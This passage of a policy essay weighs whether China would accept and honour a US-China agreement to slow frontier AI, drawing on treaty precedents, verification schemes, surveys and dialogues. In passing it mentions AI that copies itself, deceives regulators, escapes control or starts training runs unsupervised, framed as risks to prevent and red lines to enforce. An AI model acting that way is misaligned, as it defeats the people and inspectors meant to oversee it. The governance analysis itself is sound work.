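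Liu Chong, of the state-linked research institute CICIR, made the most constructive suggestion, which was that China and the United States work out shared terms for AI risks, including when training should slow or halt. The scholars Cai Cuihong, Sun Chenghao and Xiao had all left the speed of training out of their proposals. An expert at such an institute would be unlikely to raise the subject if it were forbidden. But agreeing on what would justify a halt is a much smaller step than agreeing to halt, and the proposal doesn't commit the Chinese government to either.

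### Hong Kong in December

Two days after Amodei's second essay, Chinese scientists and advisers discussed the proposed slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Other outlets picked up the South China Morning Post's account, including The Free Press Journal in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The title is misleading because the people the article quotes rejecting the calls are not Chinese leaders. The most senior adviser among them, Gao Wen, directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and belongs to a national advisory committee on AI.

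"Development is paramount," Gao said. He didn't think regulators should hold back progress over any single worry, and wanted them to focus on making AI trustworthy. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who runs an institute on AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

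Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, said recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report on the forum, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He warned that a company might not know in advance when one of its models would cross the limits set for it. Xue preferred to focus on how models behave, though an American safety researcher could use his warning as an argument for slowing down.

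The speakers in Hong Kong agreed with much of Amodei's description of the problem but disagreed with his remedy. Gao's exception even overlaps with the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But Gao's rule, as reported, might not stop an AI system from helping to design a much more capable successor if the system did not change its own goals.

By then Amodei and Altman had both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt his company's competitive position. If they did slow down, Ma was wrong that no company would. But outsiders have largely had to take the companies' word for it, and the news doesn't appear to have changed the speakers' minds.

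### Rejecting a slowdown or rejecting the terms

The replies could mean either that China rejects any slowdown or that it rejects only a slowdown on terms that keep the United States ahead.

The Hong Kong remarks are the best evidence for the first reading. Gao opposed a slowdown on the grounds that development matters most, which would be a reason to oppose even a perfectly fair agreement. Gong's preference for market forces also supports this reading, though his remark about vested interests was partly a complaint about who was asking for a slowdown. TC260's safety framework, published on the same day as China Daily's editorial, also gives priority to development.

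China Daily's and Xin's objections to exclusion and to locking in an advantage support the second reading, as does CCTV's first principle. Liu's proposal fits it too, because discussing when training should halt would have little point if China had ruled out a halt. The Foreign Ministry's statement is consistent with both readings.

China Daily's objection to China being left out doesn't show that Beijing would agree to a slowdown if it were included, which is a problem for supporters of the second reading. Complaining about unfair terms commits a government to nothing, and one that would refuse any slowdown has good reason to blame the terms.

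The rejection also gives hawks little evidence that Beijing opposes every slowdown, because almost any Chinese government would refuse terms like Amodei's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government opposed to every slowdown would reject such terms 99 times out of 100, and that one opposed only to unequal terms would reject them 95 times out of 100. After the rejection, somebody who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that Beijing opposes every slowdown at only about 51 percent.

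Even an equal slowdown can keep the United States ahead. If both countries halved their rate of progress, China would need 14 months to cover a gap that it now covers in seven. Xin's objection to locking in advantages would apply to that agreement, but China Daily's objection to exclusion would not if China had helped write it. People who say that China only wants fair terms should explain which objection they mean. If Beijing won't accept any limit until it has caught up, the second reading is not much more encouraging than the first.

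The table sets out how Beijing would probably respond to three offers, depending on what it objects to.

| Offer | Objects to any slowdown | Objects to exclusion and new restrictions | Objects to staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China helps write the rules, but American restrictions keep tightening | Talks, but accepts no limit | Asks for the tightening to stop | Accepts no limit |
| Both countries slow by the same proportion, and Washington adds no restrictions meanwhile | Refuses | Accepts, or bargains over details | Refuses, or asks for chips |
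| Both accept a ceiling that only American models have reached | Accepts until its own models get close | Accepts | Accepts |

China's response to the second offer would be the most informative. Almost everyone in Beijing would welcome the third, because China would give up nothing at first, so its acceptance would reveal very little. If Beijing refused the second offer, Washington could add chips to it. Beijing might then accept if its objection had been to staying behind, but probably not if it opposed any slowdown.

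Washington isn't going to make such an offer soon, because its leaders have also rejected a slowdown. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

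A Chinese analyst could use these statements to argue that the United States would refuse a deal. The analyst could say that American leaders want to win, don't fear AI enough to stop and have publicly rejected the idea, so China must not slow down. Most Americans who work on AI policy would object that this ignores disagreements in Washington, the effect of a better offer and the difference between a politician's remark and a negotiating position. They should apply the same objections to claims about China, although disagreements in Beijing are much harder to observe.

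Liu's suggestion would allow a smaller test that doesn't require Trump to support a slowdown. American officials could use the AI dialogue to ask which test results or accidents should make a company stop a training run. China would give up little by agreeing on a list, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it would ever stop a run. But if Beijing refused even to discuss the list, with no limit attached and no new restrictions proposed, it would be much harder to blame the refusal on the terms.

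## Whether a Chinese commitment could be relied on

The third step of the refusal argument, that nobody could rely on a Chinese promise to limit AI, combines three doubts. China's leaders might sign a deal without meaning to keep it. They might mean to keep it but later find that their interests had changed (Fearon's commitment problem). Or they might cheat without anyone noticing. Inspectors can catch a government that cheats, but they can't stop one from openly withdrawing. A clause that makes withdrawal slow and difficult can discourage that, but it doesn't help inspectors find a secret data centre.

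### Bad faith at signing

McGuire thinks that Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology, and that it will treat any limit on Chinese AI as arms control, which it has long refused to accept in any substantial form. Leading Chinese military strategists have argued that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. By contrast, Washington and Moscow signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both.

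McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. The United States could loosen export controls and hope for goodwill in return, wait for an AI disaster to frighten China's leaders, or apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers. That means tightening the controls until American AI is so far ahead that Beijing wants limits on it for its own protection. He thinks China would then comply because it would expect the United States to detect any cheating with its superior models and punish it.

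Under this plan, China would comply out of fear rather than good faith. That might be enough, but only if the United States could detect violations, and McGuire also says that any agreement would be "impossible to verify". He may mean impossible at present, but he doesn't explain how a better model would find a hidden training run. He calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor" but gives no examples.

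Good faith also matters less than he suggests. Even a government that signs cynically will keep a deal if it expects to be caught cheating and to end up worse off as a result. The risk is greatest when one side gets its reward first. If Washington delivered chips in January in return for inspections in December, a Chinese government that never meant to allow the inspections would gladly sign. If China had to declare its large data centres and admit inspectors to one of them before any chips arrived, a government planning to cheat would be more likely to refuse, so signing would be stronger evidence that it intended to comply.

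### A later change of interest

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks with China but opposes formal limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to show how a partner can leave an agreement. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage, and for about a decade they built ships to fit the limits. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. By then the other navies had spent years planning around rules that no longer bound Japan.

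Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty is a good example, but Japan left openly, and the treaty required two years' notice. The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other signatories had time to respond. Whether a notice period would work for AI depends on how quickly the departing country could pull ahead.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a cap on the computing power used in training should end and how a country could leave it. The eight existing agreements he examined mainly cover what happens when one party wants to leave, with little on when their restrictions should end. He recommends a fixed term, after which an organisation founded at the start of the term would set the conditions for developing AI safely. Under his proposal, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice.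 He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

Finke had in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The same notice would give the United States less protection against a Chinese withdrawal, because China could prepare its data and engineers before announcing it. The remedy is for both countries to stay ready to resume training, so that neither gains much by leaving first, though that readiness would also make the deal easier to abandon.

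Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a good reputation is valuable because it keeps other countries willing to trade and make agreements, and he is unsure whether a country with very advanced AI would still need their cooperation. A government that thought it was months away from superintelligence might not care much about its reputation. A change of interest is therefore a greater danger to a halt near that point than to a modest limit agreed early. This applies to Washington as much as to Beijing.

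### Cheating that nobody detects

R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that kept the treaty had none. R Street thinks AI would be similar because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage". The size of a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

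However, the convention has no inspectors, so the Soviet case shows what can happen when nobody checks. Germ research also fits into ordinary laboratories, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Most proposals therefore count chips rather than parameters, which R Street has in mind. AI Frontiers suggests making the leading chip producers hand over records of what they made and sold, comparing the total with the chips in declared data centres, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden data centres.

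R Street has a stronger case on research. A few engineers with a modest number of chips might find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, and counting chips would not reveal it. Whole-lab inspection is meant to solve this problem. Inspectors would work inside each company, where they could question employees and read (but not change) internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could then enforce narrower rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or a ban on AI systems starting training runs by themselves.

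*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concludes that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. R Street's claim that nobody could tell a compliant programme from a violating one is therefore too strong, because it is roughly true for outsiders who rely on satellites but much less true for inspectors with physical access.

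Getting access for inspectors is the harder problem. China now makes many of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need records from Huawei and SMIC as well as from Nvidia and TSMC. Inspecting Alibaba would reveal nothing about a laboratory run by the People's Liberation Army. AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose few trade secrets because spies can already steal them, but a government that knows it has spies in its laboratories may still not want to admit inspectors who could also be spies.

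Inspectors can also lose access. Under New START, the last treaty that let American and Russian inspectors count each other's warheads, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the pandemic halted the visits in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments relied largely on their own intelligence before the treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, a government that expels inspectors gives the other country a warning, which the Soviet biologists never did. If that happened under an AI deal, the other country could still slow its rival with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, according to AI Frontiers, though a deal that relied on such threats would be tense.

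Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would gain 10 from a secret training run if nobody noticed and lose 30 if somebody did, because the United States would resume training and add sanctions. China could then expect to benefit from cheating only if the chance of detection were below 25 percent. But if its leaders believed the run would bring a decisive advantage worth 300, inspectors would need to catch it more than 91 percent of the time. How good verification must be therefore depends on what China's leaders believe about AI. A government that wants cheap models for factories is much easier to police than one that expects a single training run to bring a decisive advantage.

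### Commitments that need little checking

Some commitments are in each country's interest whatever the other does. McGuire himself says that both countries want to prevent the release of models that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon. China would be safer if a Chinese company withheld such a model, even if an American company released one. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also needs little checking, because it is hard to imagine Xi wanting a machine to decide on a nuclear strike.

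Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear policy. The University of Pennsylvania research centre has begun a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept.

The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 is a weaker case. An army might gain by letting AI act without waiting for a person, so each side would have a reason to cheat. An incident channel falls in between. A government would want to warn the other about an escaped AI agent that it couldn't stop alone, but it might stay silent about an embarrassing accident at home.

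R Street would accept most of this, since it favours hotlines and voluntary norms. The third premise of the refusal argument is therefore wrong about the least demanding deals. It is much stronger when applied to a cap on training, because a country that cheated might gain a great deal and the other country would need inspectors to detect the cheating.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

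In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. The two governments set up a regular dialogue and a hotline for complaints. Before the summit, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and had signaled that it was preparing sanctions.

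China seems to have complied for a while. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and Xi's reorganisation of the army may explain part of it. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and Beijing denied it. The dispute was hard to settle because the promise depended on the hackers' purpose, and stolen designs for a jet engine can help either an aircraft company or an air force.

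McGuire could fairly use this case to show that pressure gets results but that they don't last. The case also shows that a Chinese promise can coincide with at least a couple of years of better behaviour, even without inspectors. The most useful lesson for AI is about how to word a commitment. A ban on training models "for military use" would lead to the same quarrel over purpose, while a limit on the number of chips in a training run would leave less to argue about. The precedent is little help in predicting whether China would accept such a limit, because giving up commercial hacking did not require China to stop developing anything.

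### Nuclear tests and nuclear exports

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the year of its last acknowledged test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is one reason it has not entered into force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test on June 22, 2020. China denied the accusation, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

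Public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The treaty's monitoring organisation detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but Washington alleges a test of only 10 tons. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places both events well over 100 kilometres from China's test site and quotes the monitors as saying that their data can't establish the cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way.

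In October an American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the monitoring system could not enforce a complete ban, and the US mission to the United Nations called the treaty "unverifiable". The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that in quiet talks with China the United States has meanwhile proposed radiation sensors, seismic instruments and advance notice of missile launches.

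Reports conflict on whether China might admit American visitors to its nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* carried a CNN report in which one source said Chinese officials had first raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities. A few days later, senior Chinese officials denied having proposed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If the source was right, Beijing is more open to foreign visitors at sensitive sites than McGuire's account suggests, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence. The same report says China refuses any discussion that could limit its arsenal.

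The test ban is a fairly close parallel to a limit on training. Monitors would probably notice a large violation of either, but could miss a small one. The risk depends mainly on how much a country could gain from violations too small to detect. For AI, that gain depends on how quickly researchers learn to train strong models with fewer chips, so a limit that was easy to monitor when signed could become much harder to monitor a few years later. The test ban dispute also shows that an accusation based on secret intelligence can damage relations whether or not it is true. An AI deal would therefore need an agreed way to investigate a suspicious data centre.

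China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, promising not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used to enrich uranium, for a laboratory that international inspectors couldn't visit. The United States decided against sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to assist facilities closed to inspectors. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports. It then went on building reactors in Pakistan, saying an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disputed this.

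That record is mixed, but it improved as China's promises became more specific. The record would matter most for an AI deal that restricted the spread of dangerous models or the sale of chips to other countries. Beijing would probably interpret a vague clause in its own favour, and some Chinese companies might ignore a clear one until the government made them comply.

### The arms talks of July 2024

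China and the United States held official talks on nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. In July 2024 China suspended plans for another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension showed that Beijing would give up a channel for reducing nuclear danger to protest a separate issue, though it broke no commitment, since the talks hadn't produced any.

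An AI deal could suffer in the same way. If China could suspend inspections whenever Washington sold missiles to Taiwan, they would be most likely to stop when the two countries trusted each other least. One remedy would be a clause that freed the other side from its limits once inspections had stopped for, say, 60 days. Beijing would then lose American limits that it valued if it kept inspections suspended.

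The suspension was also less complete than it looked. Xi agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months later, and by 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing nuclear matters again on the sidelines of larger meetings. So an AI agreement might survive a dispute over Taiwan, particularly if the leaders had made it themselves.

### American promises, seen from Beijing

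Chinese officials have the same doubts about the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. When it left the Iran deal, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would stop the next president from leaving an AI deal.

In October 2026, a few weeks after the United States and China announced their AI dialogue, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and urged the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

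On November 16, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting American chips abroad. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a threshold amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

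The rule reversed earlier American policy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously told companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. The department's announcement described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm takes as a sign of a split within the government. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials would be discussing safety with the head of a department that had just helped cut off their companies' access to chips.

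The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry didn't say which promise Washington had broken. The results that both governments announced in September did not include a limit on export controls. Trump may have said more in private, or Beijing may regard any new restriction as contrary to the spirit of the meetings.

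The rule is therefore weak evidence that the United States breaks its written commitments, and better evidence that American policy can change suddenly for reasons that have little to do with China's behaviour. Chen Hong of East China Normal University made the latter point in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributing the "rather hastily" issued rule to domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. A state newspaper chose to quote him, but WilmerHale's reading of the announcement partly supports him.

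In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping relations on course was to take concrete action on what they had agreed, according to Global Times (2026). Washington could partly address this concern by promising in writing not to tighten chip controls while China complied with an AI deal, but a later president could revoke that promise. A treaty would carry more weight but would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. McGuire's policy would make the problem worse, because he wants Washington to tighten controls during the talks and keep them off the agenda.

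### Whether Western texts report these doubts

News reports do relay Chinese complaints about US conduct. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, reported China's claim that the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, and suggested that the dispute might affect the AI dialogue. A few specialist publications go further. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) includes a Chinese author's argument that the United States had never taken China's concerns seriously.

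The sceptics' papers mostly do not discuss whether Beijing has any reason to trust an American promise. McGuire examines at length whether China would keep a promise, but does not address the reverse. R Street's examples of governments that broke treaties are Japan, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq, not the United States. Supporters of a deal do only a little better. Finke and AI Frontiers apply the same rules to both countries, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that the United States might be the one to revoke inspectors' access. Neither reports what anyone in China thinks about that possibility.

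The omission affects their conclusions. In the earlier worked example, China would sign a deal without payment if it put the risk of disaster above about 7 percent. If it expected the United States to cheat, that threshold rose to about 13 percent. If China put the risk at 10 percent and refused to sign, a Western author might conclude that it didn't care about the danger, when it actually doubted that the United States would keep its word.

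## How Chinese views could be gathered and weighed

Beijing might turn down an American proposal to limit AI because its leaders don't fear the technology much, don't trust Washington, or want better terms. Western authors couldn't tell which reason applied without better evidence from China. Researchers have several ways of collecting it, but most measure what people in China think or say about AI, and few even roughly measure what terms anyone there would accept.

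### Surveys

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited through Treehole, an online platform open only to current students at each university, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. Eighty percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent expected the reverse. About 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. (The summary at the top of the article misprints this as 31 percent, so anyone who quotes only the summary will get it badly wrong.)

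Two of the questions bear on an AI deal. More students opposed than favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, by 43 percent to 35 percent. American polls on similar questions in 2023 found between 51 and 61 percent in favour. But about 61 percent of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and only 26 percent agreed.

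The students' answers about catastrophe depended on the question. Only 17 percent worried that AI could threaten the human race, and the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. An author could therefore cite the same survey to argue either that elite Chinese students dismiss the danger or that it is near the top of their concerns about AI.

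The main risk in such surveys is that people give the answers they think the authorities want. Respondents had to provide their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so they may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li point out that strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's preferences. Support for a pause is harder to explain this way, because Beijing hadn't called for one.

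The Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs, found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of Chinese respondents. Just over 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91 percent thought an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Both surveys suggest that regulating AI is much more popular in China than stopping it.

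*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes a more recent survey of the general public, conducted in December 2025. In it, 2,036 people in China and about 12,000 in six other countries compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. In China, the preference for safety was weaker and not statistically significant.

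Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. This is compatible with the students' belief in cooperation, since a person can think that safety requires the two countries to work together and still want Beijing to write China's rules. The samples also differ, since the students came from two elite universities and the survey respondents from a commercial online panel. Nearly a third of the Chinese respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding inattentive people in all seven countries barely changed the results.

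Polls of general attitudes are less useful to a negotiator. Fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents to a University College London survey worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 percent of Americans, considered AI more beneficial than harmful. But Asterisk warns that many Chinese people remember losing their jobs in the widespread layoffs of the 1990s, and that an outsider may mistake their fear for optimism. Someone who embraces AI for fear of being left behind would give a pollster the same answer as an enthusiast.

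The Chinese public can be suspicious of the United States and still favor deals with it. Respondents to the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a yearly survey by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, believed that Washington was trying to contain China but supported economic and trade cooperation with the United States. They may not extend that support to AI, and pollsters can't ask whatever they like. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), the authorities often restrict or ban polling, and the researchers behind the poll it describes took care to avoid some kinds of answer.

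Surveys of Chinese AI experts are much rarer. The Center for Long-Term AI asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", and 76 percent thought it could be achieved, though most didn't expect it before 2050. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what such people believe now. International surveys reach few Chinese experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 272 specialists in AI risk, but only 17 of the 211 who gave a region were in Asia, and they may not all be Chinese.

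In July 2026 Finke proposed surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what risks they see and which remedies they find most promising. He expected contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thought the survey might uncover unexpected agreement across borders. Nobody appears to have carried it out yet. It would be worth doing, although an expert can consider a limit on training the best remedy and still oppose it on the terms Washington offers.

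### Comparing public statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compared what technical and policy leaders in the two countries had said about AGI. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, searched for terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). The paper found similar fears in both countries, including fears of AI that rapidly improves itself and AI that escapes control. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, had compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humankind might have been better off never discovering uranium.

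But they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and a search like that will find worried people in almost any country. They say they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely these risks are, and they call the Chinese scholars who fear for humanity's existence an influential minority. Their study shows that such people exist and hold senior positions, but not how common they are. MIRI's memo has the same limit because it selects its quotations in much the same way.

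Researchers could make a better comparison by choosing the speakers before looking at what they had said. They could list 50 Chinese and 50 American experts based on the positions they hold, collect everything each published in a year, and count those who dismissed the danger or never mentioned it.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, came closer to this. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments and companies, and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or form of governance each discussed. They excluded international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people, which is less likely to be empty talk aimed at foreigners. They graded the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

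Authors in both countries agreed strongly on fairly undemanding subjects. They wanted AI systems to be reliable and transparent to users, thought AI could help with safety, and favoured consulting companies and experts. They agreed moderately on dangerous capabilities and on testing models. They agreed weakly on risk assessments and the disclosure of information, both of which a verified limit on training would probably require.

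Even moderate agreement can hide a difference in meaning. CAICT, the government-affiliated research institute, tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help somebody build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A diplomat who knew only that both countries test models for chemical risks might wrongly assume that they were testing for the same danger.

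The American part of the comparison also went out of date quickly, because many of the quotations came from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded after the researchers had finished their analysis. The Chinese part is dated too, since they collected their documents in April 2024, before TC260 published any of its three safety frameworks. Two of the researchers graded each subject independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Without a formal measure of how often they agreed, it is hard to know whether another team would have reached the same grades.

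Counting what Chinese organisations do avoids some of these problems. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, showing that the monthly number of frontier AI safety papers published in China rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any model they released over the past year. Because research and testing cost money, these figures are better evidence of concern than speeches.

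### Unofficial talks

Track 2 talks can show what informed people will discuss when they don't have to defend an official position. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published its own research reports and three reports on terminology. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that many experts in both countries have similar concerns about where AI is heading, regardless of their political differences.

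She is well placed to judge the people she has met, but organisers choose whom to invite, and people who find the talks worthwhile are more likely to return. A Chinese official who considers AI safety an American trick probably won't attend. The center's introduction to the collection gives the number of rounds and publications but doesn't list the participants or explain how they were chosen, so outsiders can't tell whether the 14 rounds reached hundreds of people or mostly the same few dozen.

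The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, have published more specific conclusions. In 2023 participants called for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a later meeting in Beijing they named red lines, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that deceives regulators. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang have all signed statements from the dialogues.

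Beijing has not accepted anything so specific, so the signatures are good evidence that some eminent Chinese scientists favour real restrictions. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese scientists in general, because the list leaves out everyone who declined to sign or would have declined if asked.

The Singapore Consensus has a wider range of participants. It grew out of meetings in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026, and the 2026 version had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT. Five of the 14 people on its steering committee work at Chinese organisations, including Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. But it sets priorities for technical research, not policy. The organisers see safety research as a subject on which rivals can cooperate without losing much competitive advantage, which is a sensible reason to start there.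 For the same reason, agreement in Singapore is almost no evidence about whether the same people would support a limit that put their own companies or country at a disadvantage.

Organisers could learn more with little extra work. They could publish how many people they invited from each kind of institution and how many came. They could also hold a secret ballot on two or three concrete proposals at the end of a meeting and release only the totals. Ten more meetings of people who already agree would add little to what outsiders know about Chinese opinion, though Thorbecke may be right to want many more talks of this kind.

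### Translation

Translation projects such as DigiChina and ChinAI show foreigners what Chinese authors write for one another, but translators choose what to translate, and their choices affect which documents other people's studies include. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, took some of their government documents from a Concordia AI report on AI safety in China. Documents on subjects that interest foreign safety researchers are probably easier to find in English than the many about factories or exports.

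A quotation can mislead even when it is translated correctly. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told an audience that "we have already lost control" while machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. As Logogram explains, he was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and at the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. In a list of quotations, though, his remark would look like a warning about AI escaping its operators. The 2021 paper on AGI that Huang Tiejun co-wrote is even more confusing, because it uses "consciousness" in one place for something that helps an AI system learn as people do, and in another for something that lets it evade human control.

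Survey questions have the same difficulty in the other direction. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they asked about "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). The Center for Long-Term AI's "strong AI" (强人工智能) covers both AGI and superintelligence, which many Western researchers expect to arrive at different times. Researchers who want to compare answers should publish the Chinese wording of each question and have a second translator translate it back into English to check whether the meaning changed.

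### Simulation games

In a simulation game, people act as governments or companies in an invented crisis and decide how to respond to each other. *AI 2027* drew partly on such games. They can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as two governments needing to use a hotline before they have decided who should answer it.

A game without Chinese players shows what the other players believe about China. If Americans play Xi in ten games and refuse inspections in nine of them, the organisers have learned how those Americans expect Xi to act. Players may also agree because they imitate one another or have read the same few essays, which would make the result look more reliable than it is.

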